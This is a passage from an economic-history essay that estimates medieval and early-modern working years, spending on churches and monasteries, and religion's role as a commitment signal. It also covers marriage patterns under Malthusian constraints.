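Very few people had this surplus. In Milanovic's tables, the richest class averages 1.3 percent of the population, and in some colonies it was far smaller. In India in 1938, for example, British officials and traders made up 0.06 percent of the population. The servants and musicians whom elites supported did work other than growing food, but on the elites' terms and often for little pay. Rural servants were the poorest class in the table for the Cracow region of Poland in 1578.

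Milanovic also finds that the richest class in each society differed from the others in having land, control of the government, capital, or membership of a conquering nation, but never in skill or enterprise. The poorest were landless labourers in many places, slaves in the Aztec Empire and the Cape Colony, and serfs in the region around Moscow.

In the worked example, landowners have a reason to use force even when land already brings in a high rent. Suppose that landowners who collect 400 in rent also seize a tenth of every wage. At first they gain another 40. Population then shrinks from 400 workers to 324, as it did with the king's tax, and rents fall to 360. The levy brings in 36, for a total of 396, slightly less than the landowners would have had without it. But population adjusts with a half-life of 115 years, so they would be ahead for nearly four centuries, which is further ahead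 than any lord had reason to look.

Coercion benefits elites even more where land is plentiful, since landowners can't charge much rent when free workers can easily find land elsewhere. The economist Evsey Domar used this argument in 1970 to explain serfdom in Russia and slavery in the Americas. It fits Milanovic's 2018 paper *Towards an explanation of inequality in premodern societies*, which used 41 social tables and found that extraction ratios were lower in densely populated countries and higher in colonies. A correlation across so few societies can't establish the cause, and many colonies had both abundant land and rulers with superior weapons.

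The Black Death suddenly made land plentiful in Europe. With a = 0.5, losing 32 percent of the workers would cut total rent by about 18 percent, so English lords had good reason to enforce the wage cap of 1351. According to VoxEU's *The top rich in Europe in the long run of history*, the richest tenth in the parts of Europe with data lost between 15 and 20 percent of all wealth and did not regain their former share until the second half of the seventeenth century.

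## How much leisure did ordinary people have?

People without land or savings were more likely to have free time than any other kind of slack. Free time is harder to measure than a landlord's rents because people didn't record it in accounts. Estimates of the working year in late fourteenth-century England range from about 105 days to 308, and most other preindustrial societies left much less evidence.

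### Foragers

In *The Original Affluent Society*, Marshall Sahlins argued in 1966 that hunter-gatherers wanted few things and could get them in a few hours a day, which left plenty of time for sleep and company. Anthropologists had previously assumed that hunter-gatherers had to look for food almost constantly.

Kaplan (2000) traces this view to a handful of studies in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, and the Kalahari Desert, in southern Africa. In Arnhem Land, Frederick McCarthy and Margaret McArthur recorded what people in two camps did over about three weeks and found that each person spent four to five hours a day getting and preparing food. Richard Lee reported that Bushmen in the Kalahari needed only 12 to 19 hours a week.

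The Arnhem Land figure of four to five hours a day comes to 28 to 35 hours a week, so these results are further apart than they look. One reason is that Lee had not counted food preparation, which the Arnhem Land figure includes. When he later added toolmaking and housework, his total rose to a little over 40 hours a week, still without childcare. The Arnhem Land figure comes from three weeks in two camps, one of which had no children, so it is very little evidence for a claim about foragers in general.

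In *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, Rahul Bhui, Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich compared a wider range of societies and counted more kinds of work. They estimate that a shift to fully commercial labour raises men's work from around 45 hours a week to 55. Women worked nearly 55 hours whether or not they produced for a market. Sahlins therefore seems to have been right that markets lead men to work longer, but the estimate of 45 hours without markets is three times the figure of 15.

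Someone who sleeps eight hours a night and works 45 hours a week has 67 waking hours left. Sahlins thought that foragers stopped working because they had all they wanted, but *How Much Is Enough* (Hawkes 1985) questions this. They may also have stopped because meat spoils, midday heat is dangerous, and a camp that hunts harder soon depletes the game nearby. If an extra hour of work brought in little food, foragers could rest without falling behind more energetic neighbours, whether or not they had all they wanted.

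### Where the 150-day year comes from

The best-known figure for how much medieval peasants worked is 150 days a year. Lynn Parramore, crediting the economist Juliet Schor, writes on the website Evonomics that peasants might have worked no more than this when wages were high, as in fourteenth-century England. Similar claims were still common enough in March 2026 for EconoFact to publish a rebuttal, *Do current Americans work four times as many days per year*.

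Parramore's article attaches the 150-day figure to the wrong century. In the passage from Schor's book *The Overworked American* that appears online as *Preindustrial workers worked fewer hours than today's*, the figure for the high-wage years of the late fourteenth century is 120 days. The 150 days are from the thirteenth century, when wages were low, and they are the days that whole peasant families spent working on their own land. Schor took that number from an unpublished 1986 paper by Gregory Clark.

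Farming the family's own land was only part of a peasant's work. Villeins, the unfree tenants of a manor, also had to work on the lord's land in place of rent. Brown and Owen report in *Medieval peasants enjoyed a surprising range of sick, annual and bereavement leave* that villeins owed between one and three days a week, depending on the size of their holding. When Richard Colleson of Warboys was ill for the whole of 1347/48, he missed 156 "works" (units of labour owed to the lord), or three a week. Schor notes that one work was usually half a day, so Colleson owed about 78 full days a year. Many villagers also worked for wages, and everybody had animals, tools, fuel and water to see to.

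The 120-day figure comes from Nora Kenyon's study of labourers in Essex. Devereaux (2025) points out in *Collections*, a series on peasant life, that Kenyon found one group of day labourers who worked 120 days a year but concluded that the normal working year was 308 days. Clark argued in 2018 for a working year of 250 to 300 days.

Schor's own average for the Middle Ages, 2,309 hours a year, is higher than her figure of 1,949 for Americans in 1987. She assumes that medieval people worked 9.5 hours a day for two-thirds of the year. Devereaux estimates 2,500 to 3,000 hours for a peasant by assuming about ten hours a day, since farm work ran from sunrise to sunset with long breaks. The length of the working day is uncertain too. Schor cites records of medieval masons that suggest 8.6 hours, which would put a 270-day year at about 2,300 hours.

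### Estimating the English working year

Few records show how many days a particular labourer worked in a year, so historians have to infer it. Allen and Weisdorf, in *Was there an 'Industrious Revolution' before the Industrial Revolution?*, start from what a family needed:

days needed = yearly cost of a family's basic goods / daily wage

In the middle of the fifteenth century, a farm labourer in southern England needed about 150 days' pay to buy a year's basic goods for two adults and two or three children. These were mostly bread, beer, beans, a little meat, cloth and fuel. A labourer needed 305 days' pay to buy them in 1616, around 250 in 1750, and 391 in 1818, when he could not have supported his family alone even by working every day of the year.

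This is the number of days a man needed to work, which may differ from the number he actually worked. Stephenson (2025), in *Industriousness and precarity*, objects that the method assumes a constant standard of living, when living standards changed over time. If labourers in 1450 worked 200 days and ate better, the formula would still give 150.

A second method compares two kinds of pay. Some workers earned a yearly wage and others a daily one. If people could move freely between the two kinds of job, both should have paid about the same over a year, so

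days worked = yearly pay / daily wage

Gregory Clark and Ysbrand van der Werf used this method in 1998 and found a slow rise, from 257 days of work a year in the late sixteenth century to 286 in the early eighteenth. In *Unreal wages?* (2018), Humphries and Weisdorf applied it to 6,800 yearly payments from 1260 to 1850 and found a much larger change. They estimate that people worked about four days a week before the Black Death, two or three just after it, and well over 300 days a year during the Industrial Revolution.

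The weak point is that yearly workers usually received food and lodging as well as cash. Cash made up less than a fifth of their pay before the plague and nearly half in the fifteenth century. Humphries and Weisdorf value the food and lodging as a fixed basket of goods, so Stephenson's objection partly applies to them too. If half of a servant's pay was board, and employers short of workers provided board worth 40 percent more than the basket, yearly pay would be 20 percent higher than estimated, and an estimate of 130 days of work would rise to 156.

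Yearly and daily workers may not have earned the same, either. After the plague, lawmakers tried to force people into yearly contracts, presumably because those paid less. Humphries and Weisdorf find that if yearly workers accepted substantially lower pay in return for security, the working year just after the plague would have been 130 to 140 days. The shortest working year in their direct evidence is from 1361–62, when some employers paid a full year's salary for 21 weeks' work, or 105 to 126 days.

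Hans-Joachim Voth's *Time and Work* (1998) uses court records instead. Witnesses often told the court what they had been doing when a crime took place, and Voth used many such answers to estimate what share of people were at work at different hours and on different days. Allen and Weisdorf convert his results into ten-hour days, and also take figures from Ian Blanchard's study of men who both farmed and mined in the Mendip Hills of Somerset.

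| Days a year | 1350–1450 | Around 1600 | Around 1750 | 1800 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard, Mendip farmer-miners | 165 | 259 | – | – |
| Allen and Weisdorf, days farm labourers needed | 150 | about 300 | 250 | 391 |
| Clark and van der Werf | – | 257–266 | 280–286 | – |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 100–150 | – | – | over 300 |
| Voth, farm workers | – | – | 231 | 343 |

The estimates agree fairly well on the direction of change, but they are less independent than they seem, because Allen and Weisdorf, like Humphries and Weisdorf, divide by the daily wage. When daily wages jump, as they did after the plague, both methods tend to produce a shorter working year, regardless of how many days people actually worked.

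Voth's figures have wide margins of error. For farm workers in 1750, one standard error either way gives a range of 186 to 277 working days a year. The rise to 343 by 1800 is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real. For workers outside farming, the rise from 306 days to 320 is well within the margin of error. *Did women have an industrious revolution?* also identifies serious shortcomings in Voth's method and expresses doubt that time spent on paid work increased in this period.

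### Feast days

The Roman writer Columella counted 290 working days in the farming year, after allowing 45 days for holidays and bad weather and 30 for rest after sowing. Devereaux thinks the medieval working year was slightly shorter, at around 270 days. Subtracting 52 Sundays and about 45 feast days from the year leaves about 268.

That calculation gives an upper limit because it assumes people kept every holy day, and many did not. Brown and Owen report that tenants on the manors of Ramsey Abbey in Huntingdonshire observed from a handful to about 30 feast days a year. Church courts fined people for working on feast days, often on their own land or for extra wages, so some peasants evidently wanted the income more than the time off. A ban on work that applied to everyone could protect a holiday that individual families might otherwise have given up to get ahead of their neighbours.

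Feast days also reduced food production less than their number suggests, because many fell between late autumn and early spring, when the fields needed little work. The Roman Saturnalia was in December, and the Christian calendar had All Saints and Martinmas in November, then Christmas. A village lost much less food by stopping work for a fortnight in December than it would have at harvest.

In 1536, during the Reformation, England abolished 49 holy days. People who still rested on Sundays could then work up to about 313 days a year. Voth's estimate of 343 days for 1800 exceeds this limit, but the underlying figure is 3,430 hours, which would fit into 313 eleven-hour days.

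### Chosen and forced idleness

A short working year can mean that people chose leisure or that they couldn't find work. Chosen leisure should be more common when labour is scarce and wages are high, and involuntary idleness when labour is plentiful and wages are low. The 120-day year of the Essex labourers fits chosen leisure, because workers were scarce after the plague, while the 150-day year of Clark's thirteenth-century families fits a lack of work, because land was scarce.

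There is reasonable evidence that labourers after the plague chose to work less. Many refused to work by the year or half-year and took jobs only by the day. The historian Christopher Dyer thinks they aimed for a certain amount of cash or goods and stopped when they had it. Economists call this a backward-bending supply of labour, meaning that higher wages lead to less work. The Mendip miners, who largely controlled their own time, worked 165 days in 1433, when wages were high, and 259 in 1598, when wages were low. Another historian, John Hatcher, suggests that employers may not have offered day labourers 250 days of work a year. Each explanation could be true of some people, but a lack of work is harder to believe in decades when lawmakers were trying to force people into jobs.

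Small farms produced a different kind of idleness, because families had more labour than their land needed. Devereaux estimates that growing wheat, barley and beans took 11 to 15 days of labour per *iugerum*, a Roman measure of about 0.6 acres, with a third of the farm lying fallow each year. A farm of nine *iugera*, just over five acres, would need 66 to 90 days of field work a year, while a father and his fourteen-year-old son could supply 435. They would need around 49 *iugera* to use all of that time, and only very rich peasants had that much land.

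The family could rent land or work for others, though a landlord would take part of what they produced. They could also weed their own fields more carefully, but each extra day would add less to the harvest than the one before. Devereaux thinks peasants generally aimed for "subsistence – and a little more" rather than working as much as possible. When another day in the field adds almost nothing, a family can spend it at a wedding without falling behind families who stay home and weed. That time is slack, even if the family would much rather have had more land.

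Crowding would therefore tend to increase this kind of free time while making people poorer. A household with half as much land has more spare days, but less food to share with guests and perhaps no money for ale. It can still have songs, stories, prayer and games, because these need time more than goods.

Hunger also made people idle. The economic historian Robert Fogel calculated that in late eighteenth-century France, the poorest tenth of the labour force ate too little for regular work, and the next tenth had enough energy for less than three hours of light work a day. His results depend on rough estimates of the food supply and of how unequally people shared it. If he was even partly right, many of the poorest rested because they lacked the energy to work, so their idle time was not slack.

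### The industrious revolution

The historian Jan de Vries argues that households in north-western Europe began to work more for the market well before factories appeared, a change he calls the industrious revolution. In his account, people gave up leisure and household production because they wanted to buy things such as tea, sugar, books and clocks.

Allen and Weisdorf find that this does not fit English farm labourers. Between 1540 and 1616, and again between 1750 and 1818, the number of days labourers had to work to buy the same basic goods rose steeply. The estimated number of days they did work rose too, so they seem to have worked more to keep up their old standard of living. By 1800, a man with a family needed 425 days' pay a year and worked 343 days. His wife and children had to earn the other 19 percent, close to the 18.4 percent that Sara Horrell and Jane Humphries found in the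 budgets of poor farming families.

London building workers fit de Vries's account much better. Between 1600 and 1750, the work they needed to buy basic goods fell from around 275 days a year to 140. Voth's figure for the days worked by people outside farming in 1750 is 306. If both numbers are right, builders were working 166 days a year for things beyond basic goods.

That estimate of the surplus may be much too high. In the Economic History Society's *How many days a year did people work in England*, Stephenson uses records from actual building work and suggests that builders may not have taken part in any industrious revolution. Her research on London sites has found working years as short as 180 days. A working year that short would reduce the surplus from 166 days to 40, and builders spent much of their remaining time waiting, unpaid, for work.

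Some of the increase in paid work may also have replaced unpaid work for the family. A woman who stops spinning for her family and starts spinning for a merchant does more paid work but has no less leisure. Estimates of paid days can't distinguish this from a real loss of free time. Humphries and Weisdorf say the "key unanswered question" is whether the English took on more work willingly or were forced to.

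People who worked longer to buy tea and clocks kept their slack, because they were trading leisure for other things they valued. The farm labourers lost the slack they had gained after the Black Death. On Allen and Weisdorf's figures, as EconoFact summarises them, a labourer had to work about 300 days a year to cover basic needs before the plague, and about as many in 1616.

The later increase in working days implies that English workers once had free time to give up. Clark and van der Werf cautiously estimate that workers around 1600 had about a month more free time each year than their descendants in the early eighteenth century. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that labourers after the plague had at least 150 more free days a year than workers in the Industrial Revolution. The earlier workers could have used that time to earn food for more children, but for generations many apparently did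 not. Some of the free time could also help families survive. A family that normally worked 200 days a year could work 250 when bread was expensive, while one already working 300 could add few more.

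## How much went to religion and art, and did it help people compete?

Labourers' free time left few traces, but many of the churches they helped to build still stand. *Church building and the economy during Europe's 'Age of the Cathedrals'* (2020), by Buringh, Campbell, Rijpma and van Zanden, uses these buildings to measure how much Western Europeans built between 700 and 1500. It compiles the construction histories of 1,695 churches in 1,144 settlements in England, France, Germany, Switzerland, the Low Countries and Italy. It records the floor area added in each phase of building and estimates volumes from the churches' heights.

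Building per person rose after 1000, and rose faster in the twelfth century. It levelled off by 1300, fell steeply during the Great Famine and the Black Death, and began to recover only in the early 1400s. In Italy it tripled between about 1060 and 1120, and after the plague it fell to roughly half its level in 1300.

Labourers were richest after the plague, when building fell, so their wages can't have driven the earlier boom. Rents might explain the boom better, but they don't explain the fall. In the wage equation, the number of people that rents can pay for per farm worker doesn't depend on population, so a plague alone should have left building per person about the same. Perhaps towns that had lost a third of their people already had more church space than they needed.

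Salvo and Weisdorf (2026), in *Holy Growth*, studied 57,022 church buildings in Italy, mostly ordinary churches and only 290 cathedrals. They find that the rate of building rose more than fivefold between the tenth and thirteenth centuries, fell only modestly in the fourteenth, and boomed again in the fifteenth and sixteenth. They include rural churches and date each building by its foundation, which could account for some of the difference from Buringh and colleagues.

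Salvo and Weisdorf also compare church building with estimates of income from 1328 onwards. Before 1861, Italians built about 1.7 percent more church floor space when income per person was 1 percent higher for a sustained period, though the margin of error is wide (roughly 0.2 to 3.2 percent). Still, van Zanden (2020), in *Church Building in the Middle Ages*, finds the general connection close enough to consider church building probably the best single indicator of economic performance for much of the period.

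Cheaper materials also led to more building. German builders began using brick around 1150, after contact with northern Italy. *From Sticks to Bricks* (Johannes 2024) finds that cities that adopted brick built about 2,500 square metres more church than those that did not. That is almost the area of Westminster Abbey, and nearly all these cities had fewer than 10,000 inhabitants. Building per person also rose, so the cities did not just use brick to build the same churches with fewer workers.

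### How many people built churches?

H. Thomas Johnson used the accounts of Westminster Abbey to estimate how much labour went into England's large churches. He first assumed that labour was proportional to a building's volume. After critics objected that it depends more on surface area, he revised his estimate to an average of at most 1,315 workers a year between 1100 and 1400. Owen reports in *The Economic Legacy of Gothic Cathedral Building* that this was less than half a percent of adult men.

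Owen thinks northern France devoted a much larger share of its labour to churches than England did. Between 1170 and 1270, it built 80 cathedrals and nearly 500 other churches of similar size. Johnson's total for England was 26 cathedrals and about seventy other large churches over three centuries. The French built six times as many in a third of the time, which Owen takes to mean eighteen times as much labour a year. Since France had just over four times as many people, she estimates that church building occupied at least 2.5 percent of men in northern France. She admits that this rests on "rather heroic assumptions".

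Owen's figures suggest a lower number. Eighteen times 1,315 is about 24,000 men. If three in ten of France's 9.2 million people were adult men, 24,000 would be 0.9 percent of them, or 1.7 percent of the adult men in northern France if half the population lived there. Owen gets a higher result partly because she treats Johnson's "less than half a percent" as half a percent. In her English population of 2.2 million, 1,315 workers would have been about 0.2 percent of adult men.

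Building costs give another check. Jones (1999), in *Gleanings from the 1253 Building Accounts of Westminster Abbey*, puts the cost of Salisbury Cathedral at £28,000 between 1220 and 1266. An unskilled labourer earned about a penny and a half a day, so this would have paid roughly 390 labourers for 250 days a year over that period. Salisbury was bigger than most of Johnson's 96 or so large churches, but even if all of them had cost as much, the total spread over three centuries would have paid fewer than 6,000 labourers a year, or under 1 percent of the men in a population of 2.2 million.

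These figures leave out thousands of small parish churches. But Prak (2008), in *Megastructures of the Middle Ages*, estimates that all building, including houses, castles and mills, made up perhaps as much as 5 percent of the medieval Western economy. *How Much did the Gothic Churches Cost?* puts Gothic churches alone much higher, at 21.5 percent of the economy of the Paris Basin between 1100 and 1250, and attributes only a small part of that to labour. Yet most of the price of stone at a building site pays for cutting and carrying it. If materials took up about a fifth of the economy, a great many people must have worked as quarrymen and carters, which is hard to believe of a farming society. Large churches more plausibly took up one or two percent of the economy in the busiest regions, and less than one percent in England.

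### Tithes, monks and church land

The Church received far more than it spent on large buildings. Households owed it a tithe, a tenth of what they produced, including the grain that farmers had to keep for seed. If farmers harvested four grains for every one they sowed, a full tithe took about 13 percent of what remained after they set seed aside. Many paid less, because they evaded the tithe or owed a fixed sum that had lost its value.

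Henry VIII's inspectors surveyed the Church's property in 1535, shortly before he dissolved the monasteries. They counted 8,000 parish churches, 650 monasteries and 22 cathedrals in England and Wales, according to The National Archives' *Snapshot of Tudor England in Henry VIII's 'Domesday'*. Religious houses owned around a quarter of the nation's landed wealth and received about half of all church income, according to an unsigned encyclopaedia article on doc.surf. If land earned 46 percent of output, the lower of the estimates for medieval England, a quarter of the land would have brought in 11 to 12 percent of output. That is an upper limit, because many tenants paid customary rents below the market rate.

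The historian George Bernard estimates that there were about 12,000 monks, nuns, canons and friars, and that perhaps one adult man in fifty was among them. That means many more men lived under religious vows than worked on large churches in an average year.

Not all of this went to worship. Religious houses also gave alms, took in travellers, ran schools and hospitals, and fed their own members, some of them very well. By the late Middle Ages, monasteries had leased out much of their land, along with their mills and tithes. The monks had become "men receiving rents", in the words of a historian quoted in *Monastic Charity and Poor Relief*. Part of the Church's wealth therefore supported a comfortable elite, much as a nobleman's rents did.

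In 845, Emperor Wuzong of China suppressed Buddhism. By the count in his edict, he closed more than 4,600 monasteries, returned 260,500 monks and nuns to ordinary life and took 150,000 slaves from the monasteries. If China then had about 50 million people, the monks and nuns were about half a percent of the population, or about 0.8 percent with the slaves included. The count could be too high or too low, since the emperor had reason to exaggerate and monks had reason to hide. On this rough comparison, Tang China seems to have supported a slightly larger share of people in religious orders than Tudor England, whose 12,000 were less than half a percent of the population.

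### Art without patrons

Churches and monasteries dominate the record because they were built to last and kept accounts. Songs and stories needed no patron, and most disappeared when people stopped repeating them. Samuel Mehr and colleagues (2019) looked for music in ethnographers' accounts of 315 societies and found it in every one. Archaeologists in southern Germany have dug up bone and ivory flutes around 40,000 years old, so hunter-gatherers were spending time on music long before there were temples or landlords.

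The anthropologist Polly Wiessner (2014) recorded conversations among the Ju/'hoansi, foragers in the Kalahari. During the day, people talked mostly about work and each other's faults, and only 6 percent of conversations were stories, compared with 81 percent by firelight. Nobody could gather food in the dark, so telling stories in the evening reduced the food supply very little. The same is true of dancing in a farming village in January. Even harsh competition gives people hardly any reason to drop activities that have so little effect on how much food they produce.

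People could also decorate things they had to make anyway. Carving a spoon doesn't make it work better, but it takes only some wood, a knife and a few winter evenings. In Wales, young men carved elaborate wooden spoons for the women they were courting. The carving may have been art for its own sake, but it may also have made them more attractive as husbands by showing their patience and skill.

### Worship as a test of commitment

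The spoons suggest that some apparently useless activities helped people compete. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Beren Millidge have both applied that idea to AI. The anthropologist William Irons proposed that religious rituals protect groups from free-riders, who accept help and give none back, because rituals are a hard-to-fake sign of commitment. *Why aren’t we all hutterites?* (Sosis 2003) sets out a simple model of how demanding a ritual must be to keep free-riders out.

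To apply the same reasoning to an invented example, suppose membership in a village brotherhood is worth 10 days' work a year to a believer, who gives and receives help, and 12 to a sceptic, who only receives it. Believers enjoy worship or think it will save them, so they find a day of ritual only as burdensome as half a day's work, while a sceptic finds it as burdensome as a full day's work.

| Ritual required each year | Believer's net gain (days) | Sceptic's net gain (days) |
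|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 10 − 4 = 6 | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| 14 days | 10 − 7 = 3 | 12 − 14 = −2 |

Sceptics join the brotherhood and take help without giving any if it requires eight days of ritual, but not if it requires fourteen. The extra six days produce nothing directly, but without them the brotherhood might break up.

Rituals that demand sacrifice may also spread a belief. In Henrich's account, people learning from others do well to distrust words alone and look for sacrifices that a nonbeliever wouldn't make. A martyr or a man who fasts for a month is more convincing than a preacher who gives up nothing. But a practice that convinces onlookers can spread even if it does nothing else for its followers, so a demanding ritual can last for centuries without making them richer or stronger.

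Monuments could also help people compete by showing rivals how much the builder could afford. England's Norman rulers built so much after 1066 that church construction per person came within 25% of Italy's peak. Southern France kept building through the fourteenth century while other regions cut back, perhaps because the Church was celebrating its victory over the Cathars, a Christian movement it had condemned as heretical. A great church could raise the standing of a bishop or a town as well.

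Monuments could also cause quarrels. At Santiago de Compostela, crowds stormed the cathedral precinct in 1116 and again in 1136. At Amiens, the church made peace with the townspeople by cutting a tax by a quarter. The Critic's *A window into the medieval mind* describes both disputes. Even if a cathedral impressed a rival bishop, it did not necessarily unite its town.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued that art and music evolved partly as courtship displays, like a peacock's tail. It would help to know whether good singers and carvers in preindustrial societies left more surviving children, but hardly anyone recorded that.

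### What happened to communes

Communes in the nineteenth-century United States can help test whether demanding worship helps groups last. They depended on members sharing the work, so free-riders could ruin them. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, recorded the rituals and constraints that 83 communes imposed, including fasts, food taboos, and limits on marriage and possessions.

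In The Economist's summary of the results, quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, secular communes were up to four times as likely as religious ones to break up in any given year. If, for example, religious communes had a 5 percent chance of dissolving each year and secular ones a 20 percent chance, about 36 percent of the religious communes would still exist after twenty years, but only 1 percent of the secular ones.

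Religious communes with more constraints also lasted longer, while secular communes with more constraints did not. This fits the example of the brotherhood and counts against the idea that any burdensome requirement keeps free-riders out. A requirement can drive out free-riders and keep honest members only if the honest members mind it less. If nobody values the ritual for its own sake, everyone loses a full day for each day of it. As the ritual gets longer, the honest member, who gains only 10 days from belonging, then leaves before the free-rider, who gains 12.

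The evidence is still only a correlation. Some of the longest-lived religious communes consisted of German-speaking immigrants, who may have stayed together because they shared a language that their neighbours didn't. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker studied 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival after they accounted for other differences. A commune's size, age and ownership of its land did matter.

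That result weakens the case that religion helps groups compete, but by less than it may seem. If religion helps communes grow and last, adjusting for their size and age removes some of its effect. Modern communes also have police, courts and welfare payments around them, so their members may depend on each other less.

Both studies are harder to apply to a medieval parish. People chose to join a commune and could leave, whereas villagers were born into the Church and owed tithes whatever they believed. Because everyone had to pay, tithes didn't show who was devout. Pilgrimages, vows and gifts were better signals because people had some choice about them. But Owen points out that clergy used miracles and vivid descriptions of hell to get donations, so many donors may have given to save their souls rather than to impress their neighbours.

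### Did moralizing gods make large societies possible?

Some researchers think the content of belief mattered too. According to the "Big Gods" hypothesis, people who believed a god would punish cheating could trust strangers more, which helped large societies form. If so, belief in gods who care about morality should usually appear before large societies do.

Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, using Seshat, a databank of past societies. They reported that moralizing gods appeared only after societies had grown beyond about a million people. Rituals that standardised religion across large populations generally came before such gods. They concluded that ritual mattered more than particular beliefs in the first rise of large societies, although moralizing gods may have helped to hold empires together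 afterwards.

Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, objected that 61 percent of the data points on moralizing gods were missing. Whitehouse's team had treated the missing values as evidence that the gods were absent. Most of the gaps concerned smaller societies, many of which had no writing and so left little record of what their gods cared about. Belief in moralizing gods could therefore seem to begin with large, literate states even if it was thousands of years older.

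The critics had already reversed the order in a 2019 preprint, *Corrected analyses show that moralizing gods precede complex societies*. The original team replied in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* that the critics had mishandled cases where a society got its gods through conquest or from more complex neighbours. But the team retracted its original article in July 2021. Retraction Watch (2021) reports that the team's own reanalysis had weakened the conclusions.

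The team published a corrected version in June 2022, according to Keio University's updated announcement of the original study. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* uses an expanded databank, and the team maintains that its main findings have not significantly changed. The correction addresses the objection about missing values more directly than the earlier reply did, but it comes from the same team and databank. Better statistics also can't remove the need to infer the beliefs of people who left no texts.

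Knowing the order of events would not settle how useful religion was. Belief in gods could have come after an empire grew and still helped it survive, or come before and had nothing to do with its growth. Seshat's data on gods also don't measure how much people spent on worship, and people can fear divine punishment without giving up a tenth of the harvest or building a cathedral.

### Useful, valued, or both

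Even if worship helped groups compete, that would not explain how much they worshipped. In the brotherhood, any requirement above 12 days keeps sceptics out, and believers accept up to 20. A brotherhood that requires 18 days could drop five of them and still have no free-riders, so those five days are slack on the strict definition. If brotherhoods competed hard, we would expect those requiring about 13 days to replace those requiring 18.

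The form of the sacrifice is also hard to explain as a way to compete. A brotherhood that asked its members to prove their devotion by digging drainage ditches would get the ditches as well as the proof. Medieval people did sometimes build bridges as acts of piety. But they also did things that look like poor ways to impress a rival or attract a spouse: they paid priests to sing masses for the dead, and masons carved details high in cathedral roofs where nobody on the ground could see them.

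Sosis's model does include an explanation for private rituals. People who pray alone may come to believe more firmly, and so find public rituals easier to bear. This is plausible, but if both public and private devotion count as support for the theory, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

People can also value something useful for itself, as they do when they enjoy the food they need to live. In the brotherhood, ritual works as a test only because believers get something out of it. They give up 14 days a year to worship and consider the worship itself worth seven of those days. A villager who loves singing in church isn't mistaken about why she sings, even if her singing also makes her neighbours more willing to help with her harvest.

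An activity people valued could therefore have survived for either of two reasons. Competition may have been too weak to remove it, in which case it was slack, and people can keep it for as long as competition stays weak. Or it may have helped the people who did it to compete, in which case its survival is not evidence of slack, however much they enjoyed it. Under strong competition, an activity that survives because it helps is safe only until somebody finds a way to get the same help with fewer resources.

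The history of church building fits both explanations. People built more when they were richer, as we would expect if they were spending what they could spare, but lords trying to outshine each other would also build more as they all got richer. Cheap brick doesn't help us choose between the explanations either, because if a church impresses people by how much it cost, cheaper materials mean it has to be bigger. The Norman churches are better evidence that building helped people compete, because their builders had just taken a country by force and had to hold it.

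Cases where people stopped spending on religion would be more informative. Henry VIII closed England's monasteries within a few years. *God and Mammon* (Peyton 2025) calls this the largest transfer of wealth in English history since the Norman Conquest. If monasteries had been essential to cooperation or defence, England should have suffered badly without them. A serious rebellion in the north in 1536 showed that many people cared about the monasteries, but the kingdom didn't collapse or fall to a rival.

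The economic effects are less clear. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2015), in *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, find that parishes affected by the closures later had more people working outside farming. They attribute this to the sale of land that had never been on the market before, so the finding does not show a benefit from less prayer. Peyton also finds slightly more people in service jobs in parishes that had more monastic land. The effect disappears over larger areas, so he doubts that monastic land was associated with higher productivity.

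England's experience suggests that a kingdom could do without monks, but it doesn't show that one could do without religion, because parish worship continued and people still had to pay tithes, some of them now to laymen who had bought monastic property. In Protestant parts of Germany, builders turned from churches to secular buildings after the Reformation, so people there evidently thought they needed fewer new churches. They could have built less overall and fed more people, but they built schools, offices and palaces instead.

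## Why did population growth not absorb everything people valued?

Landowners could pay for churches and palaces out of their rents, however poor everyone else was. Ordinary people had no such income, and in the Malthusian model population growth absorbs any gain they make. Yet many of them kept some of what they valued, because customs held down births, disease and war killed many people, and some of what people enjoyed did little to help them raise more children.

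### Late marriage and fewer births

In 1965 the demographer John Hajnal drew a line across Europe from Trieste to St Petersburg. West of it, the average age at marriage was 23 or older for women and about 26 for men, and 10 to 20 percent of adults never married, according to Wikipedia's *Hajnal line*. The encyclopaedia article *The European Marriage Pattern* adds that three-quarters of western European women were still single at 25. Couples were expected to set up their own households, and many people had to save for years first.

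*Does the European Marriage Pattern Explain Economic Growth?* (Dennison and Ogilvie, 2014) compiles 4,705 observations of marriage age, celibacy and household form from 39 European countries between 1500 and 1900. The table shows some of the averages, most of them based mainly on data from after 1700.

| | Women's average age at first marriage | Women who never married (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 27.8 | 11.3 |
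| Austria | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Netherlands | 26.5 | 9.5 |
| England | 25.2 | 11.3 |
| Northern Italy | 24.1 | 11.8 |
| Russia | 20.0 | 9.3 |
| Bulgaria | 19.1 | 0.6 |

Women who marry late lose some of their most fertile years. If every wife had a child every two and a half years until she was forty, women who lived to forty would have 5.3 children each with the English averages and 8.3 with the Bulgarian averages, counting women who never married. In their 1981 reconstruction of England's population history, E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield found that births per woman rose from about four in the mid-seventeenth century to about six in the early nineteenth, mostly because more women married and married younger.

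Where nearly all women married young, other practices limited population growth. Breastfeeding for several years makes another pregnancy less likely, and Ju/'hoansi foragers typically had children about four years apart. In parts of China and Japan, some parents killed newborn babies. Cruel customs could give a society a high subsistence income. DeLong (2022), in *The Solow-Malthus Model*, points out that killing girls, or feeding them only after their brothers have eaten, raises subsistence income just as late marriage does, because fewer women live to bear children.

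Small changes in births can have large effects on income. Suppose a population has 35 births a year for every thousand people, and a third of the children die young. If later marriage cuts births by a tenth, population growth falls by about 2.3 percentage points a decade. In the English estimates used earlier, doubling income raised growth by about 4.5 points a decade, so income would have to be roughly 43 percent higher for the population to hold steady. If population responds to income as strongly as those estimates allow, income would have to be 18 percent higher. Late marriage raises income more where population responds weakly to income, because a larger rise is then needed to make up for the missing births.

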